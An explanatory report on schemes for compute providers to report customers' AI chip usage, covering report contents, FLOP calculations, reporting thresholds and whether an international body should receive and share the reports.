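# Reporting AI Compute Usage: Whether an International Body Should Receive the Reports and Who Should See Them

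## What a compute usage report is and why its destination matters

A compute usage report is a statement of how much AI computing power a customer used, over what period and, in some schemes, for what purpose. The compute provider, which is the company that rents the AI chips to the customer (usually through a cloud service), files the report with an authority. "Compute" means the computing work that AI chips do, or their capacity to do it, and building and running any leading AI system takes a great deal of it. Since 2023, researchers and technology companies have proposed schemes under which providers would report their largest customers. Several of these schemes would send the reports to a national government, and others would send them to an international body. People who favour an international body disagree about who should be able to read the reports.

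### Chips, FLOP and who does the counting

AI chips are specialised processors, housed by the thousand in large data centres. Training uses them to build or improve a model from enormous quantities of text, images or other data. Inference uses them to run the finished model and produce outputs, such as a chatbot's answers. Both require a lot of computing. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts OpenAI's use in 2025 at roughly half research and training and half inference.

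The unit of account is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A chip's speed comes in FLOP per second, and the size of a job comes in total FLOP. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), a set of proposed checks on the use of American AI chips, gives the sum that a provider would do for each customer:

total FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips

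Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it actually reaches. A chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, running at 40 percent utilization for a day (86,400 seconds), does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A thousand such chips running for a hundred days do about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Providers already hold most of these numbers, because they bill by the chip and the hour. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that providers could probably also tell training from inference without opening a customer's files. Inference needs constant internet traffic to serve users, for example, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored close by. Without access to the customer's code and data, the provider cannot see details such as which data went into the model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test.

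Few companies would have to report. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, so a rule that bound a few providers would reach two of the world's largest AI developers.

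Reporting by compute providers would not cover all developers in the same way. Epoch AI estimates that five leading developers used the equivalent of about 6.1 million Nvidia H100 chips in December 2025, with OpenAI and Anthropic accounting for about 2.9 million. The other three, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI, belong to companies with large chip fleets of their own. The estimates have wide margins of error, but they suggest that outside providers could report on a little under half of the five developers' computing. For most of the remainder, the developer or its parent company would be reporting on itself. Heim and Fist's group want the same duties to apply there, so that a technology company cannot escape them by labelling its usage "internal".

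Some companies both supply compute to others and use it themselves. Google's chips serve its own AI lab, its other products and outside cloud customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. One of those customers is Anthropic, a direct competitor. Google's reports on Anthropic's usage and on its own would not be equally reliable, even if they used the same form.

Each provider also sees only its own customers' use of its own machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that such records leave out chips on a customer's own premises and do not add up usage across providers, and that a customer can split its work among several providers or jurisdictions. If a developer rents from three companies in three countries, and each company reports to its own government, each government sees only part of the developer's usage. Somebody has to combine the reports, which is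 one practical reason why their destination matters.

### Customer checks and neighbouring kinds of report

Most proposals build on the know-your-customer check, a practice from banking. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) describes how it works in the United States. A bank must identify its customers and the people who really own them, examine risky ones more closely, keep monitoring them, and report suspicious activity to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a unit of the Treasury. Few banks complied with the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then brought a sharp rise in filings.

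A provider uses a check of this kind to establish who the customer is, and a usage report to pass on how much compute the customer used. It can check customers without reporting their usage. Heim and colleagues think it will often be right for the provider to keep the usage records and hand them over only under existing legal powers, such as a warrant. They see a case for compulsory reporting when a customer undertakes a large training run.

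The bank model fits training better than inference. A company that trains a large model is a big, identifiable customer with a job that lasts weeks or months. Inference can consist of a large number of small requests, many of them sent by software, and *Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that nobody has worked out how customer checks would operate for inference.

Usage reports are easy to confuse with several other documents that governments collect or might collect.

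A chip registry lists who holds which chips and records their transfers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) discusses an international registry separately from usage reporting, since most AI development happens on rented chips and the owner's name reveals little about who is renting them. A safety report comes from the developer and describes how a model behaved in tests. An official could learn from a usage report that a company had used 10²⁵ FLOP, but not whether the resulting model was dangerous. An incident report follows a failure or a near miss, whereas a usage report can arrive before anything has gone wrong.

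Public disclosure of environmental costs is different again, because figures for a data centre's energy or water use do not identify its customers. In June 2026 the United Nations launched a transparency initiative that asks AI companies to publish the full environmental cost of their data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UN chief calls on AI firms to come clean on environmental costs* (2026).

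### Where the proposal came from

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, imagined an "International AI Agency", a name that echoes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Karnofsky's agency might be anything from a private nonprofit, which could monitor only companies that agreed to it, to one backed by a treaty. It would track the projects closest to developing very powerful AI and act against dangerous ones. Karnofsky wanted it to share some sensitive information with cautious developers without publishing it. Compute providers have only a minor role, as companies that might favour customers the agency had endorsed.

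In May 2023, two companies published proposals within three days of each other, one for an international authority and the other including reports on customers' compute use. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) called for "something like an IAEA", an international authority that could inspect and audit any AI effort above a certain level of capability or compute. OpenAI thought that tracking compute and energy use might make the idea workable, and that companies and then individual countries could begin before any such authority existed. The post does not mention customer checks. Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023) proposed licensing the data centres behind the most capable models and requiring their operators to know their customers. As "one possible approach", Microsoft suggested that operators report to a regulator any compute use on the scale of a large training run.

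By September 2023 the White House was considering a rule that would make cloud companies disclose customers who bought compute above a threshold, Semafor reported. An executive order that October, since revoked, took up part of the idea for foreign customers. Some critics warned of a surveillance programme. Semafor's reporter raised a concern about incentives, because Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, would have to report to the government on start-ups that rented its chips to compete with OpenAI.

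Egan and Heim published the fullest early design that October. Under their scheme, the US government, in consultation with industry, would set a threshold in total FLOP and review it regularly. A provider with enough chips to take a customer over the threshold would track each customer's running total. Before a customer crossed it, the provider would verify the identities of the company, its directors and its owners, and ask in general terms what the compute was for. It would then compare the customer with "high-risk" profiles written by the government. Warning signs might include being on a US sanctions or export-control list, strong ties to a country of concern, money from an unclear source, or a request for far more compute than today's leading models need. The provider would report customers who matched a profile and keep records on the rest. A new unit in the Department of Commerce would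 run the scheme and could order a provider to cut off a customer who broke the rules.

This is narrower than a general usage report. An ordinary American laboratory could train an enormous model, pass its checks and never appear in a government file, unless the size of its order matched a profile. Later proposals are broader. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* proposes that providers list each customer's total FLOP twice a year.

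### What the reports are for

The most common aim of reporting is early notice. Semafor gave the example of a company in the Middle East that starts to build a powerful language model on Amazon's cloud. With a reporting rule, American officials would learn of the project while it was still under way. This is plausible because, as Egan and Heim observe, customers who need thousands of chips usually have to negotiate for them in advance. But the reports could still come too late, since a three-month training run can begin and end between two half-yearly reports.

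Reports would also help to enforce rules on developers. If a law requires safety measures for large training runs, a government cannot penalise a company for skipping them unless it knows the run took place. Without reports from providers, it relies mostly on what developers themselves tell it. To be useful for enforcement, the reports need to reach someone with legal power over the provider or the customer, which at present means a national government.

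The last aim is to reassure rival states. Sastry and colleagues recall the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength created political pressure for the United States to build more missiles. Secret computing projects could have the same effect, and reliable figures on compute use might calm the fear. But Sastry and colleagues concede that the figures might intensify a race in some cases. Collecting them in one place also creates a prime target for spies.

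These aims favor different destinations. A report that stays within the Department of Commerce can give the US government early notice and help it enforce American law, but it does nothing to reassure China. China will be reassured only if someone it trusts outside the United States sees at least part of the information.

### Trigger, recipient and reader

Discussions of "reporting to an international body" tend to run three decisions together.

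A reporting rule involves three decisions. The first is what triggers a report, which may be an amount of usage, a suspicious feature of the customer or a scheduled date. The second is who receives it. The recipient is the authority with which the provider files, such as a ministry, an accredited auditor or an international organisation. The third is who may read it. A reader is anyone with permission to see all or part of a report, whether or not the provider filed it with them.

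Banking shows that the body that receives a report need not be the only one that learns from it. American banks file with FinCEN, a national agency, but its counterparts abroad can still learn from such information because 166 national units share intelligence through the Egmont Group. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the best-known international body in the field, sets the standards that member states write into their own laws and lists countries that fail to apply them. Egan and Heim had the FATF in mind when they proposed an eventual intergovernmental organisation for compute, which would share risk information and align standards. Such an organisation would be very different from an agency with which Amazon or Microsoft would file directly.

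Choosing who receives the reports does not settle who can read them. An international body could receive every report and show member states only yearly totals. Two governments could also collect reports at home and exchange them in full, without an international body. Someone who objects to an international recipient may be objecting to who they expect would then read the reports, and changing the rules on who can read them might answer that objection.

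More recent proposals differ on who should receive the reports. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have companies report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs to their own governments, and also proposes an international agency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) does not settle whether governments or an international regulator would require providers to check customers and log usage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes furthest, proposing a coalition of states that would locate AI chips, monitor their use and prohibit the largest training runs, with a technical body to coordinate verification.

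As of early December 2026, no international body appears to receive reports on individual customers' compute use. The United Nations has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which every country has a voice, and an independent scientific panel, which gives all countries the same evidence. Secretary-General António Guterres described both to the Security Council in November, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Going by his description, neither takes filings from companies. The day before he spoke to the Council, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

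## Deciding what a report contains

The contents of a usage report affect who can safely see it. A government might announce publicly that an unnamed customer had passed a threshold, but it would hesitate to share the customer's name, owners, chip count and dates. For each possible field, a scheme's designer needs to know whether the provider already holds the information, how reliable it is, and what a competitor or rival government could infer from it.

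In a hypothetical example, a customer rents 20,000 AI chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of an Nvidia H100. The provider is headquartered in one country, the chips are in a second, and the customer is a company in a third.

### The customer and its owners

Egan and Heim took their list of identity fields from banking. For the company, it includes proof of incorporation, the registered address, the directors and a tax number. For each owner, it includes date of birth, nationality, home address and the number of a government identity document. Anyone who holds at least 25 percent of the company or has substantial control over it counts as an owner.

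Providers already collect some of this information. Heim and colleagues read the privacy policies of large and small providers and found that these providers typically hold customers' names, billing addresses, card details and IP addresses. Customers can fake much of it, and a shell company can hide the real owner. But very few customers rent on this scale, so a provider could investigate each one thoroughly, as banks do with risky clients.

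Whether a report names the end user can matter a great deal. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. According to *Closing the Remote Access Loop* in Issues in Science and Technology, this became known only because Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents. A report naming the university could have revealed it sooner. The end user may not be the account holder, though, so Egan and Heim would also have providers look into anyone to whom a customer sublets its chips.

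The ownership field has become more important since 19 November 2026, when an American rule began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to certain foreign companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An operator can't tell whether it needs a licence without tracing a large customer's ownership to its ultimate parent.

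The name alone reveals little about a well-known laboratory, but it reveals the existence of a start-up or government project that has announced nothing. The directors' birth dates and home addresses help the provider check the customer, but they add nothing to a statement of compute use and can stay in the provider's files. Sending them abroad would also risk legal trouble, since the European Court of Justice has struck down two arrangements for moving personal data from the EU to the United States.

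### Chips, places and dates

The type of chip, the number of chips and the hours of use are the most reliable fields, because the provider bills for them. Heim and colleagues judge them "highly difficult or impossible" for a customer to alter. Customers rarely share an AI chip, so it is clear which account used the hours. In the example, 20,000 chips running 24 hours a day for 90 days come to 43.2 million chip-hours.

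A competitor could use that number to estimate what the rental cost. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Department of Commerce, assumed a price of $5 per chip-hour. At that price, the rental would cost about $216 million. Sastry and colleagues point out that competitors and rival states can use figures on training compute to work out how much they would have to invest to match a model. Leading laboratories increasingly keep such figures secret, sometimes from most of their own staff.

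The provider also knows exactly where its chips are, but the report in the example needs more than a single location. It needs the provider's country, the country where the chips are, the customer's country, and the parent company's country if that is different. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the November rule to the use of data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Naming the country is probably enough. A street address adds nothing about the customer's usage, and providers disclose little about the location or capacity of their large data centers.

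Start and end dates are in the contract and are just as reliable. They become revealing when combined with the number of chips. A competitor that learns that a laboratory's 20,000-chip training rental ends on 31 May can guess that a new model will follow within months and time its own release accordingly. Several years of such reports would show how fast the laboratory was growing. A government could compare the figures with those for its own companies to estimate how far ahead or behind they were.

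Giving only the quarter, or filing after the rental has ended, would remove much of this information, but also the early notice that many supporters of reporting want. The US Department of Commerce (2024) favored early notice in a proposed rule on foreign customers who train large models. Providers would have had 15 days to report, starting when the transaction occurred or when they knew of it, according to Nixon Peabody's *Overview of the new rules regulating infrastructure as a service* (2024). Being aware of a high probability that it had occurred counted as knowing.

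### From chip-hours to FLOP

If every chip in the example ran at its peak speed for all 90 days, the customer would do:

20,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.56 × 10²⁶ FLOP

No customer reaches this ceiling, because chips sit idle while they wait for data or when something breaks. At 40 percent utilization, the customer would have done about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The provider can work out the ceiling from its invoices. To get the lower figure, it must either assume a utilization rate or take measurements from the machines. Heim and colleagues describe several kinds of measurement, including counters inside each chip, the flow of data into and out of its memory, and the power it draws. Power is a rough guide because it does not rise in proportion to the work done. Some providers already collect such data. Even a perfect measurement covers everything the customer ran, which might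 be one large model or a dozen small ones plus some failed experiments, so it gives only an upper limit on the compute used for any single job.

The choice between the two figures can decide whether a report is made. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level in the revoked American executive order of 2023, the customer never crosses if the estimate counts. It would have to keep its chips at 64 percent utilization for the whole 90 days to actually reach 10²⁶. The ceiling is above the threshold, so if the ceiling counts, the provider knows when it signs the contract that the customer will cross on day 58. Heim and Egan suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of a threshold, which here would come on days 29 and 47.

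The ceiling is the better trigger for a report because a customer can lower it only by renting less, and an auditor can recompute it from the bills. It will trigger reports on some customers who leave chips idle or use them for work other than AI. To account for that, the report can also include the estimate and a note on how the provider made it.

The rule also has to specify the peak speed, because a chip runs faster when it calculates with less precise numbers. Sastry and colleagues use 990 trillion FLOP per second for an H100, which is its speed with 16-bit numbers. Two companies that made their own assumptions could file very different numbers for identical rentals. Heim and Egan correctly equate 10²⁶ FLOP with 48,000 H100s running for 60 days at 40 percent utilization. Heim and colleagues equate the same total with about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent, but at 10¹⁵ FLOP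 per second per chip, that comes to about 1.6 × 10²⁶.

Heim and colleagues propose that providers estimate the rate of compute use as well as the total. A developer could stay below the threshold at two providers by switching from one to the other partway through training a model. Its rate of use, which peaks at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second in the example, would still show that the developer had access to a very large cluster.

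### What the chips were doing

Training and inference differ in how they use chips as well as in their internet traffic. Training links thousands of chips over fast connections and keeps them steadily busy. Heim and Egan expect the chips that serve a public model to be less busy at night, when fewer people use it.

Software can learn to recognise such patterns. Heim and colleagues cite a study of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster, in which classifiers distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95 percent accuracy. They doubt that the result would carry over fully to commercial clouds, because researchers in this field ran most of the jobs themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware. An error rate of 5 percent may also be too high when a mistake means wrongly reporting a customer to a regulator. Reinforcement learning is also difficult to classify because the model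 generates many answers and then learns from their scores, which mixes the patterns of inference and training.

A customer might disguise a training run. That would waste computing, and on a run costing tens of millions of dollars, the waste might be enough to deter most customers. In 2024, the Department of Commerce was still asking the public which warning signs should create a presumption that a customer was training a large model, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*.

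For now the evidence supports a coarse label, such as "mostly training", "mostly inference" or "unclear". Even this label has some value to a competitor, because a customer that moves thousands of chips from training to inference is probably about to launch something.

The customer's stated purpose is the weakest field. Egan and Heim acknowledge that it is hard to verify, and some cloud services make it technically impossible for the provider to see a customer's data. The provider can still compare the stated purpose with the chips' activity. If a customer says it is serving a chatbot but the activity looks like model training, the provider has a reason to ask questions. Having customers choose from a short list would be safer than free text, which is likely either to be too vague ("AI research") or to reveal too much about an unannounced product.

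### What can stay out

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between declaring who owns large groups of AI chips and declaring how the owners use them, and treats ownership as less sensitive. Knowing that a company owns a large data center does not help a competitor build a model. An enemy could use the information to choose military targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk.

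The usage declarations that Baker and colleagues have in mind contain far more than the fields discussed so far. They include a developer's training code, its training and usage data, and its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Because anyone who stole the weights would have the model, Baker and colleagues want developers to declare these things only through technology that lets an inspector test them without taking a copy.

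Checking rules about the models themselves, such as a rule that a developer must test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it widely, can require access to the developer's code, data or weights. A usage report needs only contracts, invoices and readings from the machines. Demanding code, data or weights as well would mean redesigning cloud services that now hide them from the provider, and a leak could then expose the developer's model as well as figures about its business.

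Usage reports are even more sensitive than a list of chip owners, especially when an authority collects them from every provider. Sastry and colleagues warn that an employee who left such an authority for a competing company or another country could take valuable knowledge with them.

### Three formats for the same rental

The fields can be combined in many ways. The table applies three formats to the example, with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

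| Format | What the provider files | If the customer splits the job among three providers | What a rival could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no flag | "Yes" if the ceiling counts, "no" if the estimate counts | Nobody notices | That someone is working on a large scale |
| Banded total with a coded customer | Customer 4471; ceiling between 10²⁶ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP; mostly training; the half-year; the three countries | The recipient can add up the bands roughly, if all providers use the same code | The rough scale of a project and perhaps whose it is |
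| Full named record | Company and parent; 43.2 million chip-hours on 20,000 chips; both FLOP figures; the three countries; exact dates; workload and purpose | The recipient can add up the totals exactly | The likely cost, size and timing of a named company's next model |

The flag reveals the least and is the most sensitive to how usage is defined, since a small change in the definition can turn a "yes" into a "no". The recipient also can't tell a customer slightly over the threshold from one at ten times the threshold. Nor can flags be added together. If the customer rented a third of the chips from each of three providers, each provider would calculate a ceiling of about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and truthfully answer "no". Sastry and colleagues see more promise in a flag generated by the hardware, a single bit indicating that a computation complied with the rules. Such a flag would be harder to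 dispute, but the recipient still wouldn't know how much compute the customer had used.

Bands and codes may be a sensible compromise for giving a general picture of the industry, but they are less useful for catching a split job. Each of the three providers would report a ceiling between 3 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, so the recipient could conclude only that the customer's total lay between 9 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range that includes the threshold. Narrower bands would help, but they would also make the customer easier to recognise.

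The code may not do much to hide the customer's identity. In 2023 Heim and Egan estimated that fewer than a dozen organisations trained models on the scale of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the report also gives the customer's country, and that country has only one large AI developer, anyone who follows the news can identify customer "4471". A scheme that relies on codes should leave out the customer's country or combine several countries into a region.

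Of the three formats, only the full record would let a regulator penalise a particular company without asking the provider for more information. It would also do the most damage if it leaked. The minimum report in the 2024 American proposal was close to a full record. According to JD Supra's *Deadline to comment on proposed rules*, it included the foreign customer's identity and information about the training run.

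It makes sense for a provider to compile the full record and keep it, even if it sends only a band or a flag produced from that record, because nobody can rebuild the record from a flag. If the recipient later has reason to ask about a particular customer, the provider will still have the details.

### When the customer buys outputs instead of chips

Some customers rent no chips but buy a model's outputs from its developer, sometimes in enormous quantities, perhaps to run thousands of automated agents or to train their own model on the answers. Heim and colleagues do not count services that sell access to ready-made models as compute providers, though they think some of the same measures could help regulate them. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes having AI companies check their users as a separate proposal from having cloud companies check AI developers. Reports on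 customers who buy outputs in bulk would likewise come from the AI company.

The developer would report which model the customer used and how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) it bought, instead of the number of chips and chip-hours. Those chip figures no longer measure a single customer's use, because the same chips serve many customers at once. Developers commonly bill by the token, so they have reliable token counts.

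The report should give only the number of tokens, without converting it to FLOP. Running a model takes roughly two FLOP per token for each parameter (each of the numbers in the model) that it uses. A customer that bought ten trillion tokens from a model using 100 billion parameters would therefore account for about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is only 3 percent of the estimate for the 20,000-chip rental, so the customer would fall below a threshold designed for training. A reader who had both the token count and the FLOP figure could also divide one by the other to learn roughly how large the model was, which many developers keep secret.

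The privacy risks are greater than with rented chips because a developer's systems process every request. The developer may therefore know a customer's real purpose much better than a cloud company could, and a regulator may be tempted to ask for the requests themselves. Those could include a patient's symptoms or a client's legal problem, typed by people who don't know which company's model they are using. Even a customer's total usage is sensitive, because it would reveal how fast sales were growing at a start-up that resells the outputs in its own app.

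A token count is also a poor guide to danger. For models in use, Heim and colleagues suggest checking whether a system can access the internet and how far it can act without supervision. The developer may know only part of this, because the customer's software often connects the model to the internet.

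## Setting the reporting threshold

Whether the 20,000-chip rental triggers a report depends on the number in the rule and on what the rule counts. A threshold can apply to a single training run, to a customer's total compute use over some period, or to the size of a cluster (a group of linked chips that can work on one job).

### What the threshold applies to

Laws with a compute threshold mostly count the FLOP that go into one model. The European Union's AI Act set its threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, while the revoked American order of 2023 and California's 2025 law set theirs at 10²⁶. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to the statutory text in the California Department of Technology's *transparency in frontier ai act*. A developer that uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it therefore exceeds California's threshold.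 Developers can calculate this total for their own models, but a compute provider usually can't, because it sees how many chips a customer used and only roughly what the chips were doing.

A provider can measure a customer's total use instead, but that would need a different threshold. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic's total use is far larger. If it had only a tenth of the 2.9 million H100-equivalents that it and OpenAI were using at the end of 2025, and ran them at 40 percent utilization, it would use about 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP every 90 days. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore miss most of Anthropic's recent models if applied per model, but if applied per customer per quarter, it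 would cover Anthropic by a wide margin, as well as companies that train nothing and simply run a popular app.

A cluster threshold is based on computing capacity, so the provider knows when it signs the contract whether a customer is above it. The revoked American order set one at 10²⁰ FLOP per second for linked machines in a single data center.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues, would limit both training runs and chip clusters. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also ban more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Scher and colleagues chose the cluster limit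 to fit the training limits. At 50 percent utilization with 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with unmonitored chips could therefore do a run that required approval, but would struggle to complete a banned one. The draft removes the ambiguity about numerical precision by counting either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

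The table shows when the example rental would reach each level if the customer used all 20,000 chips for one model at 40 percent utilization.

| Level | Where it comes from | What it applies to | The 20,000-chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Draft agreement | A training run (approval and monitoring) | Reaches it in 21 minutes |
| 10²³ FLOP | Draft agreement | Further training of an existing model (ban) | Reaches it in 3.5 hours |
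| 10²⁴ FLOP | Draft agreement | A training run (ban) | Reaches it in 35 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Training of one model | Reaches it on day 15 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | Revoked US order; California law | Training of one model | Never reaches it |
| 16 H100s | Draft agreement | A cluster | About 1,250 times the limit |
| 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Revoked US order | A cluster | One-fifth of the level |

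If the threshold applied to the ceiling instead of the estimate, the customer would cross 10²⁵ FLOP on day 6. The result also depends on the assumption that all the chips work on one model. A customer that trained twelve models of equal size would use about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on each. Each model would fall below the European level but still break the draft agreement's ban.

### How many customers each level would catch

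Providers don't publish how many customers exceed any given level. The best available substitutes are counts of models and the size of the rental each level implies. The chip numbers and costs below assume chips like those in the example, running at peak speed, and the price of $5 per chip-hour that Heim and Egan used in 2023.

| Level | Chips needed to reach it in 90 days | Cost of the rental | Models above it |
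|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 12,900 | $139 million | A small number in 2025; forecast of about 10 by 2026 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,290 | $14 million | More than 30 in mid-2025 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 129 | $1.4 million | 50 to 100 in mid-2025 |
| 10²² FLOP | 1 or 2 | $14,000 | No count |

The figures for 10²⁶ come from the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025), which cites a forecast by Epoch AI. The forecast also shows the number growing rapidly after 2026. The count for 10²⁵ comes directly from Epoch AI, and the count for 10²⁴ comes from the draft agreement.

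These counts cover only models that outsiders know about. McCandlish said that people outside Anthropic generally overestimate its figures, so some models that outsiders place near 10²⁶ may have used less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Another user pointed out in reply that "most" models is consistent with the largest ones, such as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶.

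Each tenfold cut in the threshold makes the smallest reportable rental ten times cheaper. At $139 million, the customers are AI developers and very large companies. At $1.4 million, they probably include university laboratories, drug companies and many start-ups. A graduate student's research grant might cover a $14,000 rental. Each additional customer adds a file that somebody has to protect, containing a name, owners, chip-hours and dates.

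The authority would learn little more about where computing is happening by lowering the threshold. It would take about 47,000 customers with 129 chips each to match the five leading developers' 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The reason to lower the threshold is that a small customer might do something dangerous with little compute, which is becoming easier.

### Why training compute is a weak guide to risk

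Compute became the usual trigger for reporting because it is convenient. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, point out that developers can't train a model without it, can estimate it before they start, and leave evidence that others can check afterwards. But they describe it as an imprecise measure of how harmful a model may be. They want a threshold that filters models for closer scrutiny, and a mechanism for updating it.

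The threshold needs updating mostly because training is becoming more efficient. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every year. A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would have stopped covering equivalent models after the first year. McCandlish attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms, and expects it to speed up as AI does more of the research. According to 凤凰网, he said that relying on 10²⁶ alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, outside regulation. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. It thinks its own training is more efficient than its competitors', so it expects the lower threshold to cover more of its models than of theirs. Its view deserves some credence because it is arguing for a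 rule that would burden it more than its rivals.

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable after its initial training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026) compared three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. After initial training they were almost equally good at predicting text, but the finished models scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index of capability. A rule that counted only initial training could miss such gains. Counting all training, as California does, solves this problem for developers but helps less with providers, because reinforcement learning can look like inference to them.

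A developer can also train a model on the answers of a stronger one, which researchers call distillation. The new model's compute total leaves out the compute used to train the stronger model. If a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP supplies the answers and the copy takes 10²⁴, the copy's total is a hundred times smaller, though it may have much more than a hundredth of the ability. The provider that rents chips to the copier sees an ordinary small job. The company that sells the answers is more likely to notice, which is one of the better reasons for having AI developers report customers who buy outputs in bulk. The draft agreement also addresses the related problem that nobody can recall a powerful model once its weights are public. Its limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training is meant at least to stop people from substantially improving such a model.

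Training thresholds don't count inference. Live Science reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The agents were running a finished model, so none of that work would count toward a training threshold. It might also add little to a customer's total. If each agent had kept one chip from the example fully busy, the job would have used at most 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 2 percent of the ceiling for the 20,000-chip rental. The true figure could be higher or lower, since a large model runs on several chips and many agents can share them. But a job that solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics could plausibly fall below every threshold now in law. A threshold on the number of chips in use at one time would be more likely to catch it.

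backslashN worries about what this means for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Such plans assume that anyone able to use the latest methods will need a cluster big enough to be under observation. If efficient methods spread, smaller clusters that nobody watches could become sufficient. Lowering the threshold postpones this problem, at the price of monitoring many more people.

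### Adding up usage across accounts and providers

Customers often have ordinary reasons to split their orders among accounts or providers, such as a shortage of chips at one provider or a foreign subsidiary that signs its own contracts. A provider can add up a customer's usage across its own accounts if it knows who owns them. But competing providers would be reluctant to share customer lists, and competition law might prohibit it, so only a recipient that gets reports from all of them can calculate the customer's total usage.

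To total a company's compute use across providers, the recipient of the reports needs every provider to identify the customer in the same way. Account names would not work for this, but a shared code tied to the customer's ultimate owner would. The recipient also needs a rule for resold chips. When one cloud company rents chips from another and rents them to its own customer, both companies record the same chip-hours, and the recipient could count them twice. Developers that own chips must also report their own use, or the total for a company that both owns and rents chips will be too low.

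Fixed reporting periods also cause errors. If the 90-day rental in the example began on 16 May, the customer's ceiling would be 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the first half of the year and 7.6 × 10²⁵ in the second. A scheme that restarted its count on 1 July would never record a total above 10²⁶. A rolling total avoids this because on any day it covers the previous six months.

Providers also have to file at a lower level than the total the recipient cares about. If a customer splits 10²⁶ FLOP among ten or fewer providers, it must use at least 10²⁵ FLOP with one of them. A filing threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP per provider therefore guarantees at least one report about that customer, while a threshold of 10²⁶ doesn't guarantee any.

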